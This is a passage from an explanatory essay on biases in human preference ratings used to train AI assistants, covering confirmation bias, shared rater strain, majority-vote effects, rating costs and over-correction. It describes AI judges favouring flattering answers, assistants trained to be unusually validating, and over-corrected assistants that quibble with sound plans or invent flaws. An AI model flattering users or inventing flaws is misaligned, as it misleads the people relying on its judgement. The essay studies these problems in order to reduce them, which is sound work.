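In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a GPT-3.5 model that they knew was usually right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's first answer every time. Offering a bonus made no significant difference.

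Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, showing raters the best case for each side could help most when an assistant has made a persuasive mistake.

In the second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A rater who already thinks antibiotics cure flu could similarly search for support, find a page that seems to provide it, and become more confident. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. A developer could therefore ask raters whether antibiotics treat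 flu before showing them the user's message or either answer.

None of these experiments measured a preference for agreement. Jain and colleagues asked about single sentences, and Recchia and colleagues about questions with two possible answers. Better fact-checking should reduce the number of false answers that raters choose because they believe them. It may not change the choice of a rater who knows the correction is right and still prefers the other answer. It also helps little in judging whether a story is ready for a magazine, because there is no reference to consult.

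### The state the raters are in

Developers usually deal with unreliable raters by asking several people and checking how much they agree. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a tendency the whole group shares. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that the raters' condition may be one source of such a tendency.

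Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, could gradually change what raters reward. Strained raters might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that move on to advice. If so, their ratings would partly reflect how they felt rather than how good the answers were. The researchers propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data from preference raters.

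If a fraction f of ratings come from people in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With a fifth of ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, which is a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.12. At the optimisation strength in the earlier worked example (β = 5), this gap would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 1.8.

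More raters would not remove the shift. Suppose that each rater would normally choose a frank answer 53% of the time, but shared strain has lowered this to 47%. The comforting answer then wins a majority vote like this:

| Number of raters voting | Chance that the comforting answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 101 | 73% |
| 1,001 | 97% |

When raters share a bias, a larger panel reaches the wrong result more reliably, because voting removes random variation but not the bias. Agreement checks don't detect the bias either, because raters who share it can agree very well. A company that drops raters who often disagree with the majority might even remove those who aren't biased.

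The same reasoning applies to any bias that raters share, including a common misconception or a preference for agreement. To detect such a bias, a developer needs a standard from outside the group, such as questions with known answers or a second group of raters working under different conditions.

Shared working conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group correlate at 0.1, their judgements carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

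Most evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where researchers and journalists have documented disturbing material, high workloads and poor support. The same contractors may supply preference raters, and some preference tasks involve conversations about abuse or self-harm. But public sources don't show how many people do both kinds of work, or whether their choices change as a result.

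A company could test this hypothesis with its own records. The hypothesis predicts that a rater's preference for validation will grow with exposure to distressing prompts, and that assistants trained on the affected ratings will be unusually validating in conversations about distress or loneliness, but not when answering neutral questions. If raters' choices stayed steady over time, after allowing for changes in topics and instructions, that would count against it. Outsiders can test only the prediction about assistants, and finding that pattern wouldn't reveal the cause, because a company might have made its assistant more comforting on purpose.

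### What better rating could cost

Careful rating is expensive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, raters earned £0.30 for scoring a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgement. At that rate, one rating for each of the 233,000 comparisons in Community Alignment would cost about $700,000. A large AI company could afford that, but five raters per comparison would cost $3.5 million. Three minutes was also often too short to catch the errors, and Wen and colleagues consider untimed judgements by experts too expensive for large-scale training.

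Developers can save money by sending people only the cases that an AI finds difficult. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters needed to judge only about 15% of the sentences. This is riskier for sycophancy than for fact-checking, since AI judges have favoured flattering answers more than people did. Human raters would never see the cases where an AI judge was confidently wrong about flattery.

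Independent raters also don't know what the user needs. They can check whether antibiotics act on viruses, but they can't know whether the user has already seen a doctor, which magazine the story is for, or whether the user found an answer too technical to follow. Some claims are about private experiences that only the author can judge. A developer could ask users to rate whether an answer was clear and relevant, and trained raters to check whether it was true. The developer would still have to judge how much weight to give each rating, and the instructions that companies publish offer little help with this.

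The least studied drawback is over-correction. Raters who have learned to distrust agreement may start to reward needless contradiction. Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 users are right. If raters reward a correction for all 200 users who are wrong, but also for one in ten of those who are right, 80 of the 280 rewarded corrections (29%) will be mistaken. An assistant trained on these choices could learn to quibble with a sound plan or invent flaws in a good story.

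None of these studies measured whether new instructions to raters cause overshooting, but a similar attempt to retrain preference models against flattery did overshoot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and balancing the data both by whether users were right and by how open they seemed to disagreement. They didn't train a model on data collected this way.

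Developers can reduce the risk by asking raters for accuracy rather than disagreement. "Choose the answer that is right about the user's claim" favours agreeing with the 800 correct claims and correcting the 200 incorrect ones, whereas "prefer answers that challenge the user" favours correcting all 1,000. Before hiring raters, a developer could test them on both kinds of case, including some where the most critical answer is wrong.
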